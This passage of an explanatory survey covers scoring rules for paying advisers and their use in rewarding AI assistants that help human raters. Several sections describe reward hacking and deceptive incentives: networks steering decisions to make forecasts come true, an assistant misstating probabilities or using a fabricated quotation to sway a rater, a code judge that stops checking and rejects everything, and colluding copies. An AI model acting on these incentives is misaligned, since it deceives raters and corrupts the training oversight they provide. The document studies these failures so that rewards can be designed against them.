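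The networks trained on accuracy alone became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising. Accuracy and utility kept improving under both types of zero-sum training, and the advantage of both types over training on accuracy alone was statistically significant.

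In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Training with two different forecasts removed this behavior faster and more completely than preventing the training process from taking the decision into account. It also appeared to work better than training against an identical copy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The main results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier rule or added more advisers.

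These experiments show that the method can work in training, but they are not a demanding test of the theory. When a network competes against an identical copy, any effect of its forecast on the decision cancels out of the training signal. Hudson notes that training is then almost the same as it would be if forecasts had no influence. The competing forecasts also came from a single network, so neither side had private information or a separate strategy.

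Ordinary training doesn't account for how a forecast affects a decision, so the networks' tendency to steer decisions was artificial. Hudson argues that the same tendency could arise in other ways. For example, a capable model might search for the report with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best after influencing people's decisions.

### What if the advisers know different things?

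Theorem 2 assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a well-informed adviser may profit from a rival's mistake. Suppose Ann knows that A has a 0.5 chance of success and B a 0.25 chance, but Ben believes and reports that the chances are 0.4 and 0.45.

If Ann is honest, the decision maker funds A, and she expects to earn 2 × (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.02 for being more accurate than Ben. If she instead forecasts 0.4 for A, the most favorable forecast for A is 0.4, which is below Ben's mistaken 0.45 for B, so the decision maker funds B. Ann then expects to earn 2 × (0.45 − 0.25)² = 0.08 for her honest forecast for B, four times as much.

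Private information also brings back the selection effect that distorts decision market prices. If the decision maker funds A partly because Ben has seen good news about it, Ann does best by forecasting A's chance of success given that Ben has seen good news.

Subsidies create a similar problem. Suppose the decision maker scores Ann against a fixed starting forecast of 0.5 for each project, as the organizer of a subsidized market might. Ann expects to earn nothing from an honest forecast for A, which matches the starting forecast, but 0.125 from an honest forecast for B, so she wants B to get the money. The market manipulator who overpriced the worse project had the same motive. A flat fee for each adviser avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which action the decision maker takes.

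If the advisers know different things, it may be simpler to pay one for recommending an action and another for forecasting its result, as described earlier. As long as the forecaster can't change the recommendation, both have reason to be honest even if their beliefs differ. But the recommender holds a share in the outcome, so someone has to rate it. Zero-sum scoring needs no such rating and suits a wider range of preferences, including those of the hospital that would rather toss a coin to decide who gets its only dose.

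Hudson considers the assumption of shared knowledge less worrying when both advisers are part of the same model. But if a model expects its copy to make the same forecast as it does, it will expect a reward of zero whatever it reports, so it has no reason to prefer the truth. To have such a reason, it must treat the copy's forecast as fixed while choosing its own, as causal decision theory recommends.

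### Collusion and commitment

Advisers who pool their earnings are in a similar position to a model that expects its copy to agree with it. Their payments always add up to zero, so a joint lie doesn't change the group's total earnings. If they care only about their scores, they gain nothing by lying, but even a slight interest in the decision gives them a reason to lie. Ann's temptation to expose Ben protects the decision maker only if she can keep the 0.18 she would earn by doing so.

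Hudson also studies only equilibria, not how advisers would reach them. Honest advisers who share the same knowledge are always in equilibrium, which makes honesty a natural outcome. But before the advisers have learned to be honest, or if one of them malfunctions, the optimistic rule can lead to a worse decision. If Ben forecasts 0.9 for B, the decision maker has to fund B. This lowers the decision maker's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25, even though Ben expects to lose 0.845. A decision maker who ignores Ben's forecast because it looks absurd is no longer following the rule the proof depends on.

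The theorem also assumes that advisers can influence events only through their forecasts. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making an event easier for everyone to predict, but an adviser can still gain by making its own forecast come true. If the decision maker funds A even though Ben gave it a lower chance of success than Ann did, Ben could raise his score by sabotaging A.

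## What changes if the adviser has a stake in the decision or must pay to learn?

Ben would sabotage project A only because of the way the decision maker pays him. Other advisers care about the decision regardless of how they are paid. A division head who forecasts demand for a new product may want the company to develop it because her division would do the work. A member of a hiring committee may misstate the chance that one candidate will take another job so that the committee makes its first offer to someone else.

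### Deducting the adviser's stake

Both examples come from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), which works out how to pay such advisers. In a third example, a mayor must hold a ceremony in either the park or a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it.

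Suppose the hall costs $2,000 more than the park, and rain on a ceremony in the park would cost the town $5,000. The mayor should rent the hall if the chance of rain is above 0.4. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.3, earns $1,000 times the Brier score, and gets a $200 kickback if the mayor rents the hall.

| Forecast | Venue | Average Brier payment | Kickback | Average total | Average total if the mayor deducts the kickback |
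|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Park | $580 | $0 | $580 | $580 |
| 0.41 | Hall | $556 | $200 | $756 | $556 |

Exaggerating costs the forecaster $24 in Brier payments but brings in $200. It is profitable for any belief between about 0.08 and 0.4.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which pays the adviser a proper score minus whatever the chosen action is worth to them:

payment = S(p, outcome) − b(action, outcome)

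Here b is the adviser's stake. The adviser gains b from the action, and the payment subtracts b, so the adviser's total is S whatever the decision maker does. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty a best choice has this form. The adviser's total must be a proper score, and the payment is that total minus the stake.

The stake can depend on the outcome as well as the action. The division head might gain influence if the company develops the product, but lose it if the product then fails. To offset this, the company would deduct money from her pay after a success and add some after a failure.

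A simpler version only compensates the adviser for any money they lose by being honest. The mayor could pay the forecaster $200 for a ceremony in the park and nothing for one in the hall. The forecaster would end up with $200 either way, which removes the reason to lie but doesn't reward careful forecasting.

The adviser also has to be willing to take part. Suppose the kickback is $600. If a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.5 says so, the mayor rents the hall, and the forecaster owes her $100, because the $600 deduction exceeds the $500 Brier score payment. A forecaster at 0.3 would receive $580, but might prefer to say nothing if the mayor seemed likely to rent the hall anyway. A flat fee of $100 solves both problems, because an honest forecaster's total, including any kickback, is then at least $600, the most that silence could bring. Since large stakes make this expensive,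 Boutilier recommends consulting advisers whose interests mostly match the decision maker's, whose stakes are small, or who are required to answer, such as employees.

The mayor doesn't have to reveal the 0.4 threshold. The mayor only has to announce the score and promise to deduct the forecaster's stake in whichever venue the mayor picks, as long as the forecaster can check the choice afterwards. Hiding the threshold while paying an ordinary score works less well. It makes lying riskier, but a forecaster who thinks the threshold is just above their belief will still exaggerate.

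Boutilier assumes that the action doesn't affect the event. It rains or stays dry wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, so the Brier score is safe in that case. With projects A and B, the decision maker can still deduct the adviser's stake, but must deduct it from a payment that already rewards good recommendations. Suppose an adviser has a 1% share of a $1 million success and would privately gain $3,000 if B went ahead. Recommending B is worth $5,500 to this adviser, and recommending A is worth $5,000. If the decision maker deducts $3,000 whenever it funds B, recommending B is worth only $2,500, so the adviser recommends A.

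### When the decision maker misjudges the stake

To set the deduction, the decision maker must know what every action is worth to the adviser under every outcome. Boutilier thinks the decision maker will usually have a rough idea, since an executive would usually know something about what a division head stands to gain. If the decision maker knows each stake to within a range of width δ, the adviser can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the decision maker always deducts the same point in the range, such as the midpoint.

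Suppose the mayor deducts $200 but the kickback is really $250. The forecaster still gains $50 if the mayor rents the hall, and will exaggerate the chance of rain whenever the Brier penalty is less than $50, which is the case for beliefs within 0.16 of the threshold. In the worst case, the mayor rents the hall when the chance of rain is only 0.24, at an average loss of about $790. With no deduction, the worst loss would be about $1,770. Deducting four-fifths of the kickback therefore removes only a little more than half of the worst-case loss, because the Brier penalty for small lies is so low.

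The mayor can do better by concentrating the penalty where a lie could change the decision. Boutilier suggests making the convex curve behind the score bend most sharply near the decision maker's thresholds, especially those where a wrong choice would be expensive. For example, the mayor could replace the Brier score with a flat fee and a bet. If the forecast is above 0.4, the forecaster wins $600 if it rains and loses $400 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 expects to lose $100 on this bet by forecasting above 0.4. With an extra $50 to gain, the forecaster now lies only when their belief is within 0.05 of the threshold, and the mayor's worst loss drops to $250. But the bet only rewards the forecaster for being on the right side of 0.4, so it gives them no incentive to make an exact forecast.

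A decision maker who pays in shares can also outweigh a stake they can't measure. An adviser with a 1% share and at most $3,000 of private gain will recommend the wrong action only if its average result is less than $300,000 below the best action's. With a 10% share, the gap would have to be less than $30,000.

Compensating advisers for their stake in the decision is more expensive in a market. The organizer of a market scoring rule normally pays only for the last forecast. But a trader who likes the current decision may leave a wrong forecast alone unless the organizer compensates them for what they would lose by correcting it. Boutilier finds no general way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of traders, even if they all have the same interests.

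### Advisers who can change the outcome

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study forecasters who can influence the event they predict. They warn that a prediction market on a terrorist attack might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release might encourage sabotage. They call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to take such harmful actions.

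The Brier rule is not principal-aligned. An employee who thinks a product has a 0.4 chance of success expects a score of 0.52 for saying so, but can score 1 by forecasting certain failure and then causing it. Under Othman and Sandholm's payment rule, the honest forecast earns 0.16 on average, while forecasting certain failure and causing it earns nothing. With two outcomes, a payment rule removes the incentive to cause failure if it never pays more for failure than for success, which is the same as never letting the adviser hold a negative number of shares.

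Shi and colleagues also prove that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned scheme can cost the decision maker on the order of n times as much as a scheme without this protection. They call this overpayment. An ordinary market costs less because a trader who lowers a forecast is betting on failure, which offsets earlier traders' bets on success. If nobody may profit from failure, the decision maker has to pay separately to give each forecaster a stake in success.

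### How large a share makes research worthwhile?

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, observe that theories of honest reporting allow tiny payments, such as a trillionth of the profit. Such a payment may be enough for an adviser who already knows the answer, but it is not enough for one who must first pay for research.

In their model, a company has to choose a project and asks experts from a business school for advice. The company doesn't know what research the experts could do or what it would cost, and can't check whether they did any. It pays them based on their combined report and the result of the chosen project. The value of research is how much it raises the company's average result above that of the best uninformed choice.

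Oesterheld and Conitzer judge a payment by its regret. Regret is how much less the company keeps after paying the experts than it could have earned if it had known everything and only reimbursed the cost of the best research. They look for the payment with the smallest worst-case regret.

Suppose research by a single adviser would raise a company's average profit by $100,000. If the adviser gets 10% of the improvement, they will do the research only if it costs them less than $10,000. A larger share makes more expensive research worthwhile for the adviser, but leaves the company with less when the research turns out to be cheap.

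| Adviser's share | Regret if the research is free | Regret if it costs slightly more than the share is worth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 25% | $25,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 75% | $75,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The best share is one half. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment, including those that reward accurate forecasts, does as well in the worst case, even if the company knows how valuable the best research would be. The company can't tell free research from research that costs almost $50,000. To keep its regret from exceeding $50,000, it can't pay more than that on average if the research is free, or less if the research costs almost $50,000. So the average payment must be exactly $50,000 whenever the average improvement is $100,000, however widely profits vary. Only a payment that rises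 in a straight line with profit meets this condition.

Giving the adviser half the improvement is expensive, and that figure comes from assuming that the company knows nothing about costs. Suppose the company knows that research worth $100,000 is available for at most $4,000. With a 20% share, the adviser would earn at least $16,000 from this research after costs. The adviser wouldn't choose a cheaper study worth less than $80,000, because 20% of its value would be under $16,000. The company therefore keeps at least 80% of $80,000, or $64,000. A 4% share would barely cover the cost of the full study, so the adviser might do a much cheaper and less useful one.

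A fixed share also directs research towards questions that matter for the decision. Suppose A has an average success rate of 0.5 and B of 0.25, and the adviser can afford one of two studies:

- The study of A will show whether its chance of success is 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. A is the better project either way.
- The study of B has a 10% chance of showing that B succeeds with probability 0.7. Otherwise, B's chance is 0.2. This study raises the decision maker's average chance of success from 0.5 to 0.52.

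With a fixed share, only studying B raises the adviser's average pay. Othman and Sandholm's payment, which also rewards an accurate forecast, averages 0.29 for studying A and 0.274 for studying B, so the adviser would choose A, the useless study. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that only fixed shares reward good recommendations without ever making irrelevant evidence more attractive than relevant evidence.

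### Sharing among several advisers

With n advisers, the payment that minimizes worst-case regret gives each adviser 1/(n + 1) of the improvement and leaves the same fraction for the decision maker. With three advisers, each gets a quarter, and the decision maker's regret can reach three-quarters of the value of the best research. The guarantee gets worse with more advisers because the decision maker doesn't know which of them can discover anything useful, and so has to give all of them a reason to try.

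The guarantee also depends on the advisers coordinating. If two studies are useless unless both are done, neither adviser has a reason to do one alone, so doing nothing is an equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore measure regret in the equilibrium that is best for the decision maker.

A decision maker who knows more about its advisers may do better by treating them unequally, even if they are identical. Suppose two advisers can do the same research at the same cost per study, and research is worth $100,000 if complete and nothing otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer's optimal shares are 40% for one adviser and 20% for the other. The regret is then at most $60,000 in each of the difficult cases:

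- The research is free, and the decision maker gives away $60,000.
- One study is enough, but it costs slightly more than $40,000, so neither adviser does it.
- Both studies are necessary and each costs slightly more than $20,000, so the adviser with the smaller share refuses.

Equal shares of one-third would raise the worst regret to about $67,000. They would encourage both advisers to do moderately expensive research, but when two such studies are necessary, their combined cost reduces the amount that can be lost. The decision maker does better by reducing one adviser's share and using part of the saving to encourage the other to do a single expensive study.

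### Paying for precision

If the decision maker wants a forecast of an event the adviser can't influence, it can use an ordinary scoring rule to encourage research. Neyman (2024) asks which rules do this best in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. In one example, a forecaster must predict which of two advertisements a user will click, and can first pay any number of workers to choose between them. Neyman models this as a coin with an unknown chance of heads. The forecaster can flip the coin today, at a cost of c per flip, before predicting tomorrow's flip.

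The forecaster learns less from each flip than from the one before. If the chance of heads is q, another flip after the first n raises the expected score by about q(1 − q)G″(q) / 2n², where G″ measures how sharply the curve of honest scores bends. The forecaster stops when this gain falls below c, after about √(q(1 − q)G″(q) / 2c) flips.

To compare rules fairly, Neyman scales them so that a forecaster who knows nothing earns 0 and one who knows the exact chance earns 1 on average. Suppose a point is worth $1,000 and each worker costs $1. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster hires about 55 workers if the true chance is 0.5, but 33 if it is 0.1. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster hires about 51 in both cases.

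The average error is about 7% smaller under the logarithmic rule than under the Brier rule, according to Neyman's index, which becomes exact as the cost of a flip approaches zero. The best possible rule improves on the logarithmic rule by only another 3%. The Brier rule is nearly optimal for someone who cares much more about avoiding large errors than small ones. Neyman's simulations suggest that these comparisons also hold at more realistic costs.

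Paying more has a larger effect than changing the rule, but the decision maker has to multiply the payment by 16 to halve the error. This is because halving the error takes four times as many flips, and the last of those flips adds only a sixteenth as much to the score as the last flip did before.

These rules are symmetric, so by Othman and Sandholm's theorem they are unsafe for an adviser whose forecasts determine the choice between A and B. They are suitable for the mayor's rain forecast, or for any other forecast that can't affect the choice.

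### Advisers who can't cover losses

An adviser with a share of the profit can lose money if the project goes badly, and many advisers can't or won't cover the loss. The next table shows what happens if a firm gives an adviser 1% of the profit but can't charge the adviser for losses. The risky plan's results are equally likely.

| Plan | Profit | Average profit | Average pay from a full share | Average pay if the firm can't charge for losses | Average pay from a full share plus $20,000 |
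|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Risky | $3 million or −$2 million | $0.5 million | $5,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |

With a full share, the adviser recommends the safe plan. An adviser who isn't liable for losses recommends the risky plan, even though it is worse, because they still gain when it succeeds.

A constant fee of $20,000 restores the right incentive, because it covers the adviser's part of the largest possible loss. The firm must pay this fee on top of the share after every decision, even to an adviser who did no research and recommended the usual plan. The fee may be affordable at a 1% share, but if the firm needs to offer a 50% share to make research worthwhile, the fee rises to $1 million. An adviser with little money is therefore much more expensive to motivate than one who can bear losses.

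The possibility of losses can also make advisers withdraw after doing the research. Suppose an adviser gains or loses half the difference between the actual profit and an expected profit of $1 million, then discovers that every plan has a lower expected profit. Honest advice would now cost the adviser money on average, so an adviser who is free to withdraw will do so exactly when the news is bad. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that neither withdrawal nor limited liability is a concern if the decision maker can always walk away with a utility of zero. That option ensures that honest advice never has a negative expected value for the adviser, but a project worth funding can still lose money, and an adviser who can't pay for that loss still needs the fee.

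### Advisers who dislike risk

The assumption that advisers care only about average pay becomes doubtful when payments are large enough to encourage research.

Suppose a firm wants to maximize its average profit and must choose between a safe plan that earns $4 million and a gamble with an even chance of $0 or $10 million. The gamble is better for the firm. An adviser with a 1% share would get $40,000 from the safe plan, or an even chance of $0 or $100,000 from the gamble. If the adviser has no other money and values wealth by its square root, the safe plan is worth 200 and the gamble 158, so the adviser recommends the safe plan. An adviser with the same preferences and $200,000 in savings would recommend the gamble, because the share is a smaller part of their wealth. Reducing the share wouldn't change the poorer adviser's recommendation, because it would lower the value of both plans in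 the same proportion.

The firm could instead make pay rise faster than profit. If it paid $1,000 times the square of the profit in millions, the poorer adviser's utility would be proportional to the profit, and they would recommend the gamble. But the firm would need to know how much the adviser dislikes risk. An adviser who doesn't mind risk would recommend the same gamble over a certain $6 million, because the gamble would pay them $50,000 on average instead of $36,000.

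If the firm pays in lottery tickets, it doesn't need to know the adviser's attitude to risk. It offers a single prize of $100,000 and gives the adviser a 10% chance of winning it for every $1 million of profit. The safe plan then brings a 40% chance of the prize and the gamble a 50% chance. An adviser who maximizes expected utility prefers the higher chance, however much they dislike risk. The adviser also never owes the firm anything. But if profits could range from −$2 million to $10 million, the firm would have to start the scale at zero chance for a $2 million loss, and an adviser whose project only broke even would still have a one-in-six chance of the prize.

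## How should an AI assistant be rewarded for its rater's verdicts?

Fees and lottery tickets help with advisers who are short of money or dislike risk. An AI assistant in training has neither problem, because its reward is only a number. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received high rewards. The trainer can set a reward of −5 as easily as 5, and the model can't go bankrupt or decline the job. However, the trainer still has to decide what to reward.

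Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe rater assistance, in which an AI assistant helps a human rater by pointing out flaws in another AI's output or doing part of the rating. The theory applies, for example, when a rater has to accept or reject a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) after reading the assistant's comments.

| In the theory | In rater assistance |
|---|---|
| Decision maker | The rater |
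| Actions | Accepting or rejecting the patch |
| Adviser | The assistant |
| Report | The assistant's comments |
| Decision rule | How the rater turns the comments into a verdict |
| Outcome | Whether the patch works, if anyone finds out |
| Payment | The reward that the trainer computes |

This mapping is an inference from the theory. Hudson makes a narrower connection, noting that AI systems already predict human preferences as part of training and that, when only one action can be taken, they could also predict outcomes for people to give feedback on.

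Decision scoring rules don't fit this setting exactly. The rater makes the decision but the trainer gives the reward, and they may want different things. A tired rater may accept any plausible patch, while the trainer wants working code, so the reward has to reflect the trainer's utility. The assistant also writes comments instead of stating a probability, so the relevant probability is the one the rater forms after reading them.

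### Four rewards for the same help

Suppose the assistant believes that a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true. Its comments can raise or lower the rater's confidence in the claim, and the rater accepts the claim if that confidence ends up above 0.5. The table shows the assistant's expected reward under three possible rules.

| Rater's probability after the help | Verdict | Reward for acceptance | Expected reward for a correct verdict | Expected Brier score of the rater's probability |
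|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Reject | 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.51 | Accept | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| **0.70** | Accept | 1 | 0.70 | **0.58** |
| 0.90 | Accept | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | Accept | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

If the trainer rewards acceptance, the reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The assistant would earn the same 1 for getting the rater to accept a claim it thought almost certainly false.

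A fourth possibility is to reward the assistant when the rater approves of its help. The table has no column for this because it depends on what the rater likes. Comments can be clear, specific and polite and still lead to the wrong verdict. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares rewards of this kind for a model that criticizes drafts. One reward depends on qualities of the criticism itself, such as whether it is specific and constructive. Another depends only on whether a judge thinks the revised draft is better than the original. The critic then gets no credit for criticism that merely sounds good, but the reward still depends on the judge's opinion of the drafts.

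Rewarding the assistant for a correct verdict applies the zero-one rule from the opening section to the rater. The assistant earns the same reward whenever the rater's probability is on the right side of 0.5, however far past it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tried this reward on a critic, which earned it by convincing a judge model of the correct verdict on a solution to a mathematics problem.

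If the rater's verdicts are partly random, the assistant can gain by moving the rater further past 0.5. Suppose the rater accepts the claim with the same probability they give it of being true. The assistant then expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for leaving the rater at 0.7, 0.66 for leaving them at 0.9, and 0.70 for making them certain. These numbers are the same as under the improper rule that pays a forecaster the probability it gave to what happened. Judge models' verdicts often vary in this way. In their main experiments, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight separate verdicts on each solution and averaged them, so an argument that turned a 6–2 split into 8–0 would earn more.

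The same thing happens when a model answers without a rater. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one as a standard choice for training reasoning models. *SanSi* (2026) notes that a model maximizes its expected reward under this rule by putting all its probability on one option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that such training will make models overconfident.

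*SanSi* corrects this by subtracting the probability the model gave to its answer from the reward. If the model gives probability p to an answer that is correct with probability q, the average reward for that answer is q − p. Training then makes the answer more likely if the model was underconfident and less likely if overconfident. On average, this has the same effect as training on half the Brier score.

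Scoring the rater's probability with a strictly proper rule also avoids overconfidence. In the table, the assistant's expected Brier score is highest when the rater ends up at 0.7. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) use the logarithmic rule this way in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Their model writes a passage, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward is the score of that forecast. They say that training on the results of the reader's real decisions would be ideal, but that those results are hard to trace back to the passage.

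### Why the reward must reflect the stakes

Some correct verdicts are worth more than others. Suppose accepting a good patch is worth 1 to the trainer, accepting a bad one is worth −5, and rejecting either is worth 0.

| Chance that the patch works | Average value of accepting | Right-or-wrong reward for accepting | Right-or-wrong reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
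| 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Accepting a patch with a 0.7 chance of working loses 0.8 on average. But an assistant rewarded for correct verdicts would argue for accepting it, because the patch is more likely to work than fail. The two incentives conflict whenever the chance is between 1/2 and 5/6, above which accepting is worthwhile.

The simplest remedy is to give the assistant the same payoff as the trainer, which is 1, −5 or 0. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that any payoff for actions becomes a proper scoring rule if the forecaster reports a belief and then receives the payoff of the best action for that belief. With these patches, the best action is to accept if the belief is above 5/6 and to reject otherwise. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it rewards the assistant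 for getting the rater's belief to the right side of 5/6 but not for making it any more accurate.

The trainer could instead use the Brier score of the rater's probability. The reward then doesn't need to include the stakes, but the rater has to know them. A rater who ends up at 0.7 will correctly reject the patch if they apply the 5/6 threshold, but will wrongly accept it if they accept anything above 0.5.

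*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) makes a similar argument about people who can either accept an AI system's answer or solve the problem themselves. A less accurate system can be more useful if people can safely rely on it in more cases, so the authors propose training the system to maximize the team's expected utility.

Some trainers have built unequal stakes into rewards for verdicts. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model to answer trivia questions for a listener model that accepts or rejects each answer. They ranked the possible results:

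1. The listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a correct answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The ranking makes accepting a wrong answer the worst result, but it doesn't determine how sure the listener should be before accepting. If the best results are worth 1, the worst is worth 0 and rejecting a correct answer is worth 0.5, the listener should accept when the probability that the answer is correct is above 2/3. If rejecting a correct answer is worth 0.8, the threshold rises to 5/6, as with the patches.

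*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tests subtracting 0.5 from the reward of a model that judges code when it wrongly accepts a program. Added to a plain right-or-wrong reward, this penalty would raise the threshold for accepting a program from 0.5 to 0.6. Matching the patches' threshold of 5/6 would require a penalty of 4.

#### When the training method removes the stakes

Training can erase differences in stakes, even if the reward reflects them correctly. The popular method GRPO, which the work on criticizing drafts also uses, compares several outputs for the same task and normalizes their rewards, usually by dividing them by their spread within the group. Accepting a good patch gets a reward of 1, accepting a bad patch gets −5, and rejecting either gets 0. If the rater accepts equally often in both groups, dividing by the spread makes the difference between acceptance and rejection equally large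 for both patches.

Suppose the assistant sees ten patches that each have a 0.7 chance of working, and seven work. Accepting all ten is worth 7 − 3 × 5 = −8. After normalization, each bad patch counts only as much as a good one, so the total becomes 7 − 3 = 4, which favors acceptance. A trainer can preserve the larger penalty for bad patches by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by its spread.

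#### When guessing pays

A reward based on verdicts also has to make checking worthwhile. *Beyond the Verdict* describes a test run that rewarded a code-judging model only for matching the correct verdict. Rejecting every program would have been right 85% of the time in the training data. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation data stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls the model made to check programs fell from 4.9 to less than one.

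A share could have the same problem. If 15% of patches work, rejecting everything earns the assistant 0 and perfect advice earns it only 0.15 per patch. The trainer could use a more balanced set of patches, or ask for evidence. In the full version of its reward, *Beyond the Verdict* gives most of the credit for rejecting a program only if the judge finds a valid input that makes the program fail. (Programs that don't compile are an exception.)

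### What known answers change

On a known-answer task, the trainer knows whether the patch works, and so can calculate what both verdicts are worth. Even if the rater rejects the patch, the trainer knows what accepting it would have done, which removes the obstacle that made projects A and B difficult.

*Narrow Decision Models* illustrates the difference with a system that routes messages to departments. If the only feedback is whether the chosen department was right, the system can't tell from a mistake which department should have received the message, so it has to learn by trial and error. If the trainer knows the right department for every message, it can apply a scoring rule directly to the system's probabilities. The best forecast is the same in both cases, but direct scoring avoids the noise from sampling one option at a time.

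Known answers also restore McCarthy's condition that the forecaster can't influence the event. Band and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the correct answer to a question doesn't depend on what the language model writes. Similarly, the assistant's comments can change the verdict on a patch but not whether the patch works.

The trainer can therefore combine a share with a Brier score of the rater's probability. The trainer gives the Brier score whether the rater accepts or rejects the patch, so the assistant can't raise it by steering the verdict. Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns outcomes that depend on the action taken. Advice can't change a known answer, just as it couldn't change the private test in the earlier example.

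When the trainer knows the answers, it can even leave the rater out of the reward. *Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a score that compares a recommendation with an external outcome, whether or not the decision maker follows the recommendation. Suppose the assistant recommends rejecting a bad patch and the rater accepts it anyway. The assistant would get 0 under this score but −5 if its reward were a share in the rater's verdict.

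This score is fairer to an assistant with a stubborn rater, but gives it no reason to explain itself well. Kenton and colleagues trained two critics, rewarding one for judging solutions correctly itself and the other for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The second task also requires the critic to communicate.

Kenton and colleagues point out that a trainer who has labels would normally use them directly instead of relying on an AI judge. The main reason to reward the rater's verdict on tasks with known answers is therefore to train an assistant whose explanations will help on other tasks. That help matters most where answers aren't known, so researchers often use "sandwiching", which *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes as testing whether non-experts with AI help can match experts. Even when answers are known, an assistant rewarded for correct verdicts gets the same reward if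 it persuades the rater of the correct answer by illegitimate means, such as a fabricated quotation.

### When only accepted work gets tested

If the trainer learns how a patch performs only after the rater accepts it, the outcomes of rejected patches are again missing. Suppose the rater must choose one of two patches for an urgent fault. One has a 0.6 chance of working and the other a 0.05 chance. The trainer gives the assistant a bonus based on the Brier score of its forecast for the accepted patch.

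An honest forecast earns an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for the better patch and 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 for the worse one. The assistant can therefore earn more by claiming that the better patch has only a 0.01 chance of working and correctly predicting that the other will probably fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against misapplying the Brier rule in this way, using business plans as their example.

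If the rater can also reject a patch, the assistant's behavior depends on its reward for a rejection. Suppose that reward is 0, and the rater accepts a patch only if the assistant gives it more than a 5/6 chance of working. If the assistant honestly forecasts 0.6, the rater rejects the patch and the assistant gets nothing. If it claims 0.84 instead, the rater accepts the patch, and on average the assistant gets about 0.40 while the trainer loses 1.4. The assistant gains from this lie for any patch whose chance of working is between about 0.3 and 5/6.

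Now suppose the trainer subtracts 1 from every Brier score but still gives 0 for a rejection. The subtraction would be harmless if the trainer scored every patch. But here an honest forecast of 0.9 leads to acceptance and an average reward of −0.18, so the assistant does better by getting the patch rejected. It therefore has a reason to understate the chances of every patch that isn't certain to work.

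A share avoids both problems. Rejecting a patch is worth 0 to the trainer whether or not the patch would have worked, so the trainer can reward the assistant without finding out. A right-or-wrong reward requires the trainer to know whether the rejected patch was bad.

The trainer could also test a random tenth of the rejected patches and multiply their scores by ten. Randomized decision markets use the same inverse-probability weighting, but it can be much more practical here because a trainer can often run a rejected patch on an isolated computer. Such a test won't reveal effects that appear only in use, such as whether a patch makes the program harder to maintain over the next year.

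### Raters who misuse honest help

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that a decision maker with private evidence follows the adviser's recommendation for that evidence. But real raters combine the assistant's comments with their own evidence, and may do it badly.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves that informative AI advice can make decisions worse if people treat it as independent of what they already know when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a rater gives a patch a 0.5 probability of working, then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the patch works as if it doesn't. The rater moves to 0.75 and, given the stakes above, should reject the patch. The assistant has seen only the same test and honestly reports 0.75. If the rater counts the test twice, they move to 0.9 and accept the patch, which loses 0.5 on average.

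An assistant with a share would do better to say nothing, or to sound less confident than it is. The advisers designed in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) can withhold a recommendation and leave the human's first decision in place.

Raters can also give advice too little weight. Suppose a rater starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway to whatever probability the assistant states. If the assistant believes the probability is 0.7 and says so, the rater ends up at 0.6 and the assistant's expected Brier score is 0.56. If the assistant says 0.9 instead, the rater ends up at 0.7 and the expected score rises to 0.58. The Brier score rewards the assistant for moving the rater to the right probability, even when that requires stating a different one.

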